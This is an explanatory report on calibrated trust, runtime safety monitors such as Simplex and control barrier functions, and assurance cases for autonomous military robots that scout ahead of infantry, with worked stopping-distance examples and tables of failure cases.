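# Explanation, runtime safety and mission assurance for autonomous systems that work with soldiers

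## What calibrated trust means when soldiers work with autonomous machines

Armed forces are fielding autonomous ground robots, drones and aircraft, which choose some of their own actions during a mission. In man-machine teaming, these autonomous systems and people share a mission and depend on each other's actions. Engineers have three main tools for making the systems dependable: explanations of what a system is doing, runtime monitors that check it as it operates, and assurance arguments that it will behave as the mission needs. Soldiers may still trust a system too much or too little. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the system's real capability.

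Much of the current interest, at least in the US Army, is in sending machines ahead of people. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, describes an August 2026 trial at Fort Bragg of autonomous trucks, drone swarms and mine detection for breaching an obstacle. She also reports that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, have proposed autonomous systems that move ahead of the troops to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. The idea has been in trials for some years. Military Times (2023) described an experimental infantry company whose robots led an urban assault. Twenty soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed open ground behind a smoke screen that other robots had laid.

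### The scouting robot

In a simple version of that job, an infantry squad has to cross 400 metres of farmland along a sunken lane. A small tracked robot goes ahead with a camera, a thermal sensor and a mine detector, picks its own path, and sends back the message "route clear". The squad leader can follow the robot, or she can send two soldiers forward to check, which takes ten minutes and exposes them both.

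The robot's reliability is the measured share of occasions on which it does its task correctly under stated conditions, which here means the share of lanes it correctly classifies as clear or not clear. The conditions matter as much as the number. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine teammate that is 90% accurate across all tests but may fail every time in poor visibility. A squad leader who knows only the 90% figure could therefore trust the robot too much on a foggy morning.

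Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. It is the extent to which the squad can actually rely on the robot in this task. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) sets three conditions. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. A robot can classify lanes very well and still fail the third condition, for instance if its green icon means "passable for vehicles" and tired soldiers read it as "no enemy". A leader who knows that robot's exact reliability figure can still badly misjudge how trustworthy it is.

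*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, and the review treats it separately because workload, self-confidence and time also affect whether a person relies on a machine. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A leader who has little trust in a robot may still follow it because mortar rounds are landing behind her.

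Soldiers can also rely on a faulty machine and get a good result by luck. Brookings describes a vision system that confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike. Enemy fighters happen to be in that building too, so the operators may never learn of the error. Similarly, if the scouting robot's mine detector has failed, the robot will report "clear" on every lane. On a lane without mines, the squad arrives unharmed and trusts the robot more the next day.

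Lee and See borrow the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse, and under-trust to disuse. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) divides misuse into errors of commission and errors of omission. The squad makes an error of commission when it follows a wrong "route clear" into a minefield, and an error of omission when its soldiers stop scanning the treeline because the robot has flagged nothing there.

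### A test with three probabilities

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, turned calibration into a test that a computer can run while a person works. It uses three probabilities:

- P_auto, the probability that the machine does the task successfully;
- P_man, the probability that the user does it successfully by hand;
- P_trust, the user's estimate of P_auto.

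In the plainest definition, a user over-trusts when P_trust is above P_auto and under-trusts when it is below. The difficulty is that nobody can read P_trust directly. Okamura and Yamada therefore look at what the user chooses, and for that they need a fourth quantity, the user's estimate of their own success rate, here written P_self. Their conditions are:

- over-trust: P_trust > P_self, and P_man > P_auto;
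- under-trust: P_trust < P_self, and P_man < P_auto.

A user who hands the task to the machine shows that P_trust exceeds P_self, so the test needs no questionnaire. To compare P_man with P_auto, designers have to estimate real success rates from sensor models or practice runs.

Suppose the squad's scouts judge lanes correctly 75% of the time and the leader knows it, so P_man and P_self are both 0.75. The robot is right 60% of the time, but she believes it is right 85% of the time. She over-trusts the robot and follows it because she thinks it is more accurate than her scouts, when it is actually less accurate. Over a hundred lanes, this habit would lead to about 15 more wrong calls than relying on the scouts.

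If the robot is better but she trusts it less, with P_auto at 0.90 and P_trust at 0.65, she sends her scouts because 0.65 is less than their 0.75. She is under-trusting the robot, which again leads to about 15 extra wrong calls in a hundred and exposes two soldiers each time.

The test judges choices, which gives it some odd properties. *CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a trust-calibration testbed, instead measures the signed gap between a person's trust and the machine's estimated trustworthiness. An alarm is triggered when the gap passes a threshold, which designers set lower where the risk is higher. If we take the gap to be P_trust minus P_auto, the two approaches give the same results on the worked cases but different results in the last two rows below.

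| P_man | P_self | P_auto | P_trust | Leader's choice | Okamura and Yamada's test | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Follow robot | Over-trust | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Send scouts | Under-trust | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Follow robot | No fault | +0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Send scouts | Under-trust | 0 |

A leader who thinks an 80% reliable robot is almost never wrong passes the test if following it happens to be the better choice, but her overconfidence could cause trouble as soon as rain makes the robot less reliable. A leader who rates the robot correctly but overrates her own scouts fails the test, even though she has judged the robot accurately. For a squad, the gap between the robot's perceived and actual reliability is probably a better warning of future trouble, while the test is a better measure of harm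 done so far.

### What the test leaves out

Both measures treat all errors alike. Suppose 20 lanes in every hundred hold mines, and two robots each classify 90 lanes correctly. The first robot's ten errors are all safe lanes reported as mined, and the second's are all mined lanes reported as clear. P_auto is 0.90 for both, but the first robot's "clear" reports are never wrong, while one in nine of the second's is for a mined lane. The leader needs to weigh the chance that a lane reported clear is mined against the delay and exposure of checking it. If entering a minefield is 50 times as bad as that delay and exposure, and a check is sure to find the mines, she should check whenever the chance is above one in 50.

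Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people also use automation to save time and effort and to reduce risk. They suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, which falls below 1 when the user has reasons to avoid doing the job by hand. If γ is 0.7 for a squad under fire, the 0.75 in the first worked case becomes 0.525. That is below the robot's 0.60, so following the robot no longer counts as over-trust. This seems right for the situation, but it also means that whoever sets γ decides which choices count as mistakes.

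A machine's reliability also changes with conditions. In Okamura and Yamada's simulation, a drone inspects roads for potholes with 90% reliability in fine weather and 50% in a storm. Trust that matches the drone's average reliability will be too low in fine weather and too high in a storm. In Lee and See's terms, trust has good resolution when large changes in capability produce large changes in trust. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's capability from moment to moment, and functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions, so that a soldier trusts a robot to detect ditches but not tripwires.

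*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects to the whole idea of calibrated trust, arguing that calibration presupposes a knowable right answer, a stable standard of trustworthiness and a fixed set of choices. In its example, a hiker at a fork in the trail follows a tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and injures their head. The objection has limited force against "route clear", which engineers can check afterwards with a detector. It is stronger against "take the left lane", because the better decision might have been to wait for dark or call off the crossing, and no reliability figure covers those options.

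### Three tools and the questions they answer

An explanation tells the squad leader what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. DARPA, the US defence research agency, listed what users want to know, and Krause (2021) reproduces the list in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*. It includes why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, and how to correct an error. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. For the scouting robot, a useful explanation might be "clear, but no thermal image for the last 40 metres". This message does not change P_auto, but it affects P_trust by giving the leader grounds to trust this report less than the last one. Tate sensibly considers explanations useful when they improve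 how people rely on the system or add to justified confidence in a claim about it.

Runtime assurance checks whether the machine's next action is still safe and determines what happens if it is not. A runtime monitor checks the action or the assumptions behind it, and a simple, well-verified fallback controller can take over if the check fails. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends tight limits on a new system's behaviour that its operators relax as evidence accumulates, much as regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from diversion airports as confidence in their engines grew. On the lane, a monitor can keep the robot from rolling into the ditch or running over a soldier. It does much less to ensure that the "route clear" message is true, because the robot can stay within every monitored limit while the message is false.

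Mission and behaviour assurance help the commander decide, before the squad sets out, whether to send a robot on a task at all. Mission assurance is justified confidence that the robot can finish the job despite damage, interference and changing conditions, for example that it can still deliver a usable report after losing a sensor. Behaviour assurance is justified confidence that its choices will stay within orders and rules, for example that it will not leave its assigned lane to find an easier path. An assurance case is the argument that links such claims to evidence. Tate points out that the commander needs enough evidence to authorise use in specified contexts, while the operator needs to rely on the machine appropriately once it is there. Appropriate reliance depends on training and interface design as well as testing.

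### What is different about military use

Konaev and colleagues call the military environment "inherently adversarial, uncertain, and lethal". The adversary is the hardest part for calibration. Reliability figures from a test range are measured on lanes that nobody arranged to defeat the robot. An enemy who learns that the robot's detector misses plastic mines will lay plastic mines, and P_auto then falls even though the machine hasn't changed. The enemy may also attack the machine itself, and a captured robot can go on sending "route clear". In Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*, Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, the director of the Army office developing these formations, worries about an adversary taking over a robot.

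Terrain or jamming can cut communications, so the leader may have only an eight-minute-old report and no video. Time is short even when the link holds. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes displays for fighter pilots who supervise an autonomous dogfight while busy with other tasks. The autonomy revised its assessment several times a second, and the designers had to slow the display so that a person could follow it. Fatigue can also change whether the leader should rely on the scouts or the robot. Krause lists it among the causes of flawed human decisions in combat. If exhausted scouts drop from 75% to 55%, the 60% robot becomes the better choice.

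Many civilian robots can treat a halt as their safe state, but soldiers often can't risk one, because a fallback that is safe for the machine may be the most dangerous option for the team. Oliverio reports that in July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that breach obstacles and minefields under direct observation and fire. If such a robot stops in the only cleared lane because its monitor has detected a fault, it holds everyone behind it in the place the enemy is watching.

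### What each kind of evidence can show

Proof and engineering analysis can show that a monitor keeps a system within its limits in every case the model covers, but not that the battlefield matches the model, and they do not predict what the squad leader will do.

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the machine's reliability, know the right answer on every trial, and can measure whether trust and reliance change when reliability does. The weakness is that participants may not be soldiers and the stakes are low. Okamura and Yamada, for example, recruited members of the public through a crowdsourcing service, and the participants faced no physical danger. Field exercises involve soldiers, real equipment, darkness and tiredness, but they allow few repetitions and many things change at once. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected trust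 measures from 114 soldiers in settings that ranged from table-top exercises to live fire, partly because existing questionnaires are based mostly on civilians and on young service members with little operational experience.

Surveys reach more people and can show which features of a system make them more or less willing to use it. They cannot show on their own whether users' trust is calibrated, because that requires an independent measure of how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no such measure and asked users to judge their own calibration, so a confident but mistaken user would score well.

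Of these sources of evidence, only the operational record involves real stakes. It can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how it happened. It can rarely be used to calculate a failure rate, because investigators report on the lane where the squad was hit, but nobody counts the lanes the robot assessed correctly.

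## What runtime assurance can guarantee, by proof and engineering analysis

Testing alone can't show that a safety-critical machine is safe enough, because the failures that matter are too rare. Rushby gives the figures for airliners in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the operating life of an aircraft type, which is about a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can test for about 100,000. If a system runs for 100,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another 100,000 is only about 50%, and the chance that it will survive a billion is negligible. By the same reasoning, if all we know about a scouting robot is that it has crossed 200 lanes without hitting anyone, it has roughly an even chance of crossing the next 200 safely.

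Engineers assure conventional aircraft software by checking its design and code against written requirements. A neural network has only training data, not written requirements, so there is little to check it against. Runtime assurance leaves the network unverified and adds a small monitor that engineers can check. In a theory that Rushby helped to develop, the combination fails dangerously only if the network misbehaves and the monitor is also faulty, so the two probabilities multiply. If the network does something dangerous on one mission in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the monitor has no faults, the combined risk is about one in 100,000. That figure assumes that the monitor checks for the right danger, receives correct data and has something safe to switch to.

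### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered the standard design, which he called Simplex. Engineers first used it to try out new and complex controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. On a ground robot it runs through these steps many times a second:

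1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action such as "drive forward at 5 m/s".
2. The monitor takes the robot's measured position and speed and calculates whether the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe after that action.
3. If it could, the switch passes the action to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the switch connects the fallback controller, which might simply brake in a straight line.
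5. Once the robot is well inside its limits again, the monitor may give control back to the main controller.

The switching rule in step 2 is predictive, because the monitor has to switch while the robot is still in a state from which the fallback can recover. A robot that is 3 m from a wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. Engineers find the set of recoverable states by analyzing the fallback controller mathematically, or by computing during operation which states the robot could reach next.

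The proof that this works is short. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, gives a version of it. The proof assumes that the monitor approves only safe actions, that in every recoverable state the fallback has a safe action which leads to another recoverable state, and that the system starts in a recoverable state. At each step the system takes either an approved action or the fallback's action, so it never leaves the recoverable states. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network's quality, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or an enemy has tampered with it.

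*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the design depends on the fallback having a simpler job than the main controller, because a controller that only has to stop the robot can be simple enough to verify. But a weak fallback restricts the main controller, because the monitor has to keep the robot out of states from which the fallback might not recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) loosen this restriction by giving a mobile robot several verified fallbacks and calculating during operation which of them can recover from which states. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the main controller was less restricted.

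Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system into a small wheeled rover. A neural network drove it along a 20 m corridor, while the monitor and fallback ran in a separate part of the computer that had sole control of the laser scanner and motors and no internet connection. As the rover approached an obstacle, the fallback capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, then stopped it until a human operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed. The rover still finished the course without a collision because the fallback slowed it near the walls.

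These runs show that the parts work together on real hardware, but they are not a proof, because the team set the speed limits by trial on one slippery floor. The team also kept the zones at the rover's sides small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and more cautious zones would have caused many needless stops.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches full control to a backup controller at once, so a robot that drifts slightly too close to a ditch may make an emergency stop when a small turn would have been enough. A control barrier function allows the smaller correction. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account.

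Let x be the state of the robot, for example its position and speed. Engineers choose a safety function h(x) that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0. The robot may then take only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side.)

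In words, the safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If h is in metres and γ is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 5 metres per second when it is 10 m, by at most 1 metre per second when it is 2 m, and not at all when it is zero. In the worst permitted case, h always falls at the maximum rate, and then h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). With these numbers the margin halves every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. Every other permitted path lies on or above that curve, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it. If a slope or a gust pushes the robot out, h becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so h has to rise and the robot returns.

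A safety filter applies the condition to each action the main controller proposes. Many times a second, it solves a small optimisation problem to find which of the actions that satisfy the condition is closest to the proposed one. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every state it covers, the robot has at least one action that meets the condition. Distance to the wall doesn't qualify for a heavy robot with ordinary brakes. If the robot is 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s, the distance is still positive, but no action can stop the robot in time. Designers therefore have to include speed and braking power in h, which takes the same knowledge of the machine as designing a Simplex fallback.

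The constant γ determines how early and how sharply the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, for a closely related condition, that one end of the range gives a permissive filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set, while the other gives one that intervenes early and gently. A drawback of filters is that they have to solve an optimisation problem in real time. Jäger and colleagues also note that they can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth between corrections.

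### A worked example

A robot is driving at 5 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes slow it by 2.5 m/s every second, but they take effect 0.4 seconds after the monitor orders a stop. The designers want it to stop at least 1 m short. It needs:

- 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 m to brake;
- 5 × 0.4 = 2 m for the delay;
- 1 m for the margin.

The total is 8 m, so the monitor must act when the wall is 8 m away. For any speed v and distance d, the safety function is h = d − (v²/5 + 0.4v + 1), which is zero at 8 m when the speed is 5 m/s. At 2 m/s the robot needs only 2.6 m.

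A Simplex monitor lets the robot drive at full speed until h reaches zero, then brakes hard. A barrier filter starts slowing the robot earlier. At a steady 5 m/s, h falls by 5 metres per second, so if γ is 1, the condition fails as soon as h drops below 5 m, and the filter steps in 13 m from the wall. If γ is 5, it steps in at 9 m. All three designs keep the robot off the wall but differ in how much they interfere with its driving.

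Now suppose that the distance sensor reads 3 m too far, so it shows 8 m when the wall is 5 m away. The robot covers 2 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 3 m when it needs 5 m to stop. It hits the wall at √(5² − 2 × 2.5 × 3) = √10, or about 3.2 m/s. The proof correctly shows that a robot that starts braking 8 m from a wall will stop in time, but this robot started at 5 m.

Assumptions other than those about sensing can also fail. In each row of this table, the monitor triggers braking when the sensor reads 8 m, as designed.

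| What differs from the model | What happens | Robot's speed on contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops 1 m short | No contact |
| The sensor reads 3 m too far | It has 3 m left to brake in | 3.2 m/s |
| Wet ground cuts braking to 1.5 m/s² | It needs 8.3 m to brake and has 6 m | 2.6 m/s |
| The delay is 1 second | It has 3 m left to brake in | 3.2 m/s |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s | The gap closes before it can stop | 2.4 m/s |

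A runtime guarantee therefore covers the machine as modelled, the world as sensed and the danger as specified. Bansal and colleagues state that their guarantee for a self-driving car assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move towards the car. Their laser-based detector is certain to find an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough, and the required height increases with distance. That restriction is reasonable on a road, but many of the people a robot must not run over on a battlefield are lying down, so the detector may miss them.

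The specification can also be too narrow. A robot that stops safely and never moves again still satisfies a specification that only requires it to avoid collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers this case by adding checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

### Allowing for bad measurements

If engineers know how wrong a sensor can be, they can account for the error in the guarantee. If they had known that the distance reading could be up to 3 m too high, they would have set the monitor to act at a reading of 11 m. One version of barrier functions does this by adding a safety buffer based on the largest possible measurement error.

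The method depends on knowing the largest error, and for a neural network that turns camera images into distances, engineers usually estimate it from data like the training data. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) simulated what happens when the data change. They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from laser scans. Using this network, an ordinary barrier filter with no buffer for error steered a small car past such obstacles without a collision in 1,000 runs. When the obstacles were large squares, triangles and stars, the car collided in 18% of runs. A four-legged robot with a camera collided in 2% of 100 trials in clear conditions, and in 97% when the researchers added fog and replaced the spherical obstacle with a cube. The filter was the same throughout, but the network gave it the wrong distances when conditions changed.

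Yun and Azizan's remedy is a buffer that widens when the network's uncertainty rises. It cut collisions in the unfamiliar conditions to zero for both robots. However, how often the car got stuck depended heavily on how they measured uncertainty. With one method, it got stuck in 4% of runs and reached its goal in the rest. With the other, it got stuck in 66%, even though that method was slightly better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones. That method's uncertainty scores rose so sharply that the filter left the car no acceptable way forward. The experiments also don't guarantee zero collisions, since the buffer relies on the uncertainty estimate rising whenever the network is wrong.

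Simpler checks can catch some sensor faults. A monitor can check whether measurements are physically plausible. For example, if the robot is driving at 5 m/s towards a wall, the measured distance should fall by 5 m each second. This check would catch a sudden jump in the reading, but not the constant 3 m error in the worked example, because that reading still falls at the right rate. To catch that error, the robot needs a second sensor that doesn't share the fault.

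### Monitors for learned components

Sometimes the output that needs checking is a neural network's perception, such as "there is nobody in the lane". No simple formula can verify this, so engineers look for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three groups, using the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

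The simplest monitors raise an alarm when operating conditions, such as weather, light or approach angle, fall outside the range the designers approved. Out-of-distribution detectors compare each input with the training data and reject those that differ too much. A third group of monitors tries to predict the network's errors directly from its outputs or internal activity.

Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, because a network may cope well with a strange image and fail on an ordinary one. On the scouting robot, an out-of-distribution detector might flag a lane under light snow that causes the network no trouble, yet raise no alarm when the network overlooks a well-camouflaged soldier on a sunny day, because the soldier looks like the leaves in the training set.

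Uncertainty estimates are one way to detect errors more directly. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This fails when all the copies make the same mistake. Consistency checks rely on the world changing gradually. Rushby gives the example of a system that reports a stop sign in three successive images, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again. Monitors can also compare different sensors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that monitoring must also cover the sensors, the data flow and the network's response time, since a correct answer can arrive too late.

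Missed objects are the hardest errors to catch because the network produces nothing to inspect. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for these errors. It reads simple statistics from inside a network that detects road users in laser scans, and tracks those statistics over several consecutive scans. The monitor was tested on 6,019 scans from real driving. In 918 of these, the network had missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car.

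To catch 95% of the scans with a miss, TRIM had to raise false alarms on 76% of the good ones, which meant about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. When set to catch only half of the misses, it still raised false alarms on 24% of the good scans. TRIM follows several scans, and a matching monitor that looked at one scan at a time did worse, needing false alarms on 82% of good scans to catch the same 95%. The network's own confidence score was worse than guessing. Crowded scenes tend to contain both more missed objects and more objects that the network detects with high confidence.

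Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight extra signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. More elaborate monitors may do better, and many of the 918 misses may have been harmless, such as a parked car that the vehicle would have passed anyway. Even so, a 76% false-alarm rate is far too high for a monitor that controls a robot's brakes.

### False alarms and late alarms

A designer can always reduce missed alarms by making the monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off for a car whose monitor is provably safe. In simulation, they kept the main system from detecting an obstacle in the car's own lane, and the car crashed in all ten runs. With a basic Simplex monitor, it never crashed. They then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The unmonitored car completed all ten runs, but the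 monitored car completed only one because the monitor kept triggering emergency stops.

Their improved design lets the monitor use the main system's lane detection to judge which obstacles matter. It completed seven of the ten runs, again without a collision. Safety engineers normally forbid this kind of sharing, because a fault in the unverified part could spread to the verified part. Bansal and colleagues prove that sharing preserves the original guarantee if the shared information is independent of the function that the monitor protects. The guarantee still doesn't cover runs in which the lane detection is wrong.

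Needless stops can be dangerous, as Rushby points out, and they also affect whether people keep the monitor on. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that frequent nuisance alerts lead operators to switch a system off. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This ranking makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off.

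An alarm can also be correct but too late. Suppose the robot in the worked example fails to detect a person ahead, and its monitor flags the miss when the person is 3 m away. The robot travels 2 m before its brakes take effect and hits the person at about 4.5 m/s. A benchmark that scores each scan separately would still give the monitor full credit for this alarm. For safety, the alarm must come while the fallback can still prevent the collision, which for this robot means when the person is at least 8 m away.

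One answer is to predict failures. Yatbaz and colleagues found that a version of TRIM could predict a miss half a second ahead about as well as it could detect a current one. At 2.5 seconds it was less accurate, and catching 95% of the misses meant raising false alarms on 87% of good scans. They caution that some of the successful predictions may have been of misses that had already begun and continued.

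Even when an alarm comes in time, the robot needs a safe way to respond, and stopping isn't always safe, as with the breaching robot that stops in the only cleared lane. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that act in the physical world, adds that stopping can also be unsafe for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. The designers of a robot that carries a casualty over rough ground would have to verify a fallback that sets the stretcher down, which is much harder to analyse than braking.

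### Standards and military programmes

The main published standard for runtime assurance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and offers it as an alternative or supplement to verifying every component in advance. Its architecture is Simplex plus an input manager that checks data before they reach the monitor or the fallback.

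ASTM distinguishes two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor triggers the fallback. The space between them must be wide enough for the entire recovery, so designers must measure every delay from the first sensor input to the end of the recovery manoeuvre. In the worked example, the outer boundary is 1 m from the wall and the inner one is 8 m from it.

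The standard also limits the guarantee to conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can fix it. Designers have to calculate this set of conditions, and operators may use the system only within it. ASTM's notation expresses the set as the intersection of the monitors' coverage and the fallbacks' coverage. For example, an aircraft whose monitor works at night but whose fallback needs daylight has no coverage at night.

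ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching back and forth. It leaves the actual rate to each project. It also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main system. Ground combat robots fall outside the standard's stated scope, though nothing in the architecture is specific to flight.

Military interest is strongest in aviation. Hobbs and Li, who wrote their paper at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, call runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. In September 2025 the United States and Japan agreed to develop it together in a project called SAMURAI, short for Strategic Advancement of Mutual Runtime Assurance Artificial Intelligence. The US Air Force's *US, Japan formalize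 SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* describes the aim as uncrewed aircraft that monitor their own performance and keep operating safely, with a view to flying them alongside next-generation fighters. The safety software that FlightGlobal describes follows the Simplex design. It would run in parallel with the main AI and switch the aircraft to a trusted fallback mode if the AI's behaviour threatened safety.

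The announcement sets out research aims but gives no performance figures. The civilian results are only a partial guide to what such a project might achieve. TRIM's figures come from ordinary road traffic and Yun and Azizan's come from simulation, and nobody was trying to fool the sensors in either case. An aircraft also can't stop and wait, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as climbing away or circling in a set area. If an enemy learns which manoeuvre the monitor triggers, the aircraft becomes easier to shoot down.

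### Why "is this person a combatant?" is harder to monitor

Some military rules translate easily into a safety function. To keep a drone inside its assigned airspace, engineers can set h to the distance from the boundary minus the room the drone needs to turn. The drone can measure its position, the boundary is a line on a map, and the turning room can be calculated from the drone's speed. Jamming or false navigation signals could corrupt the position measurement, as with the faulty distance sensor. But everyone agrees on what the rule means, and engineers can check afterwards whether the drone obeyed it.

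Dario and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings, and can identify and formally define the hazards. The rule "Do not fire at anyone who isn't a combatant" meets neither condition. No sensor measures combatant status, which depends on what a person is doing, which side they belong to, and whether they are wounded or have surrendered. A farmer with a rifle can look identical to an armed fighter in a thermal image.

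The barrier condition is also hard to apply to such a rule because it works by slowing the approach to a boundary, which requires a margin that shrinks gradually. A fighter can drop his weapon and raise his hands in a second or two, and the drone must then not attack him. Before that, there may be nothing a monitor could measure to tell that he was close to surrendering.

Designers could train a second neural network to check the first one's judgement. This would probably catch some errors, but the second network would lack what made the monitor trustworthy. Rushby argues for monitors on the grounds that checking is usually much easier than doing, as when checking that an aircraft's wheels are down is easier than landing it. But checking whether someone is a combatant is the same task as deciding it. The second network would have no written requirements either, and it could share the first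 one's mistakes if it learned from similar images.

Engineers can enforce measurable limits around target identification. A monitor can block a weapon outside a set area, after a set time, or until a human operator has sent a release command. Engineers can verify these limits in the same way as a stopping distance, and the limits reduce the number of people a wrong identification could harm. Within these limits, however, the identification still depends on the network and the operator, and the monitor would register no violation if the weapon hit a surrendering soldier.

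## How monitors, explanations and tests are combined in an assurance argument

A commander deciding whether to send the scouting robot ahead of a squad needs proof that it can stop in time. She also needs to know how often it misses mines, whether it can finish the lane in fog, and whether the squad leader will understand its messages. Different specialists collect the evidence on each point, and an assurance case joins it into one argument.

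*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes how specialists who work separately can miss a weakness. In its example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but doesn't know that a printed patch could fool the robot's camera and cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The security testers look for familiar software flaws and never try the patch, so the robot passes both reviews with the weakness still present.

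### Building the case

The top-level claim in an assurance case is about the whole system. In the standard form given by Kapusta and colleagues, it states that within a defined scope, the system will do what its users need without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Engineers break this claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to prove or test, then set out the evidence for each and the assumptions behind it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also tells them to write down and answer "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

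For the scouting robot, the top claim might be that on farmland lanes of up to 400 m, where its sensors can see at least 6 m, it gives the squad a usable report without unacceptable danger to anyone. A small case for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: the robot doesn't hit people | Stopping-distance proof, brake tests | Distance readings are at most 3 m too high | A soldier is lying below the laser beam |
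| Detection: it misses the mines on fewer than 1 in 1,000 mined lanes | Trials on lanes with buried mines | Enemy mines resemble the test mines | The enemy switches to plastic mines |
| Mission: it reports in time, even after losing a sensor | Trials in which engineers disable sensors | The radio works for a few seconds every few minutes | Jamming lasts for the whole mission |
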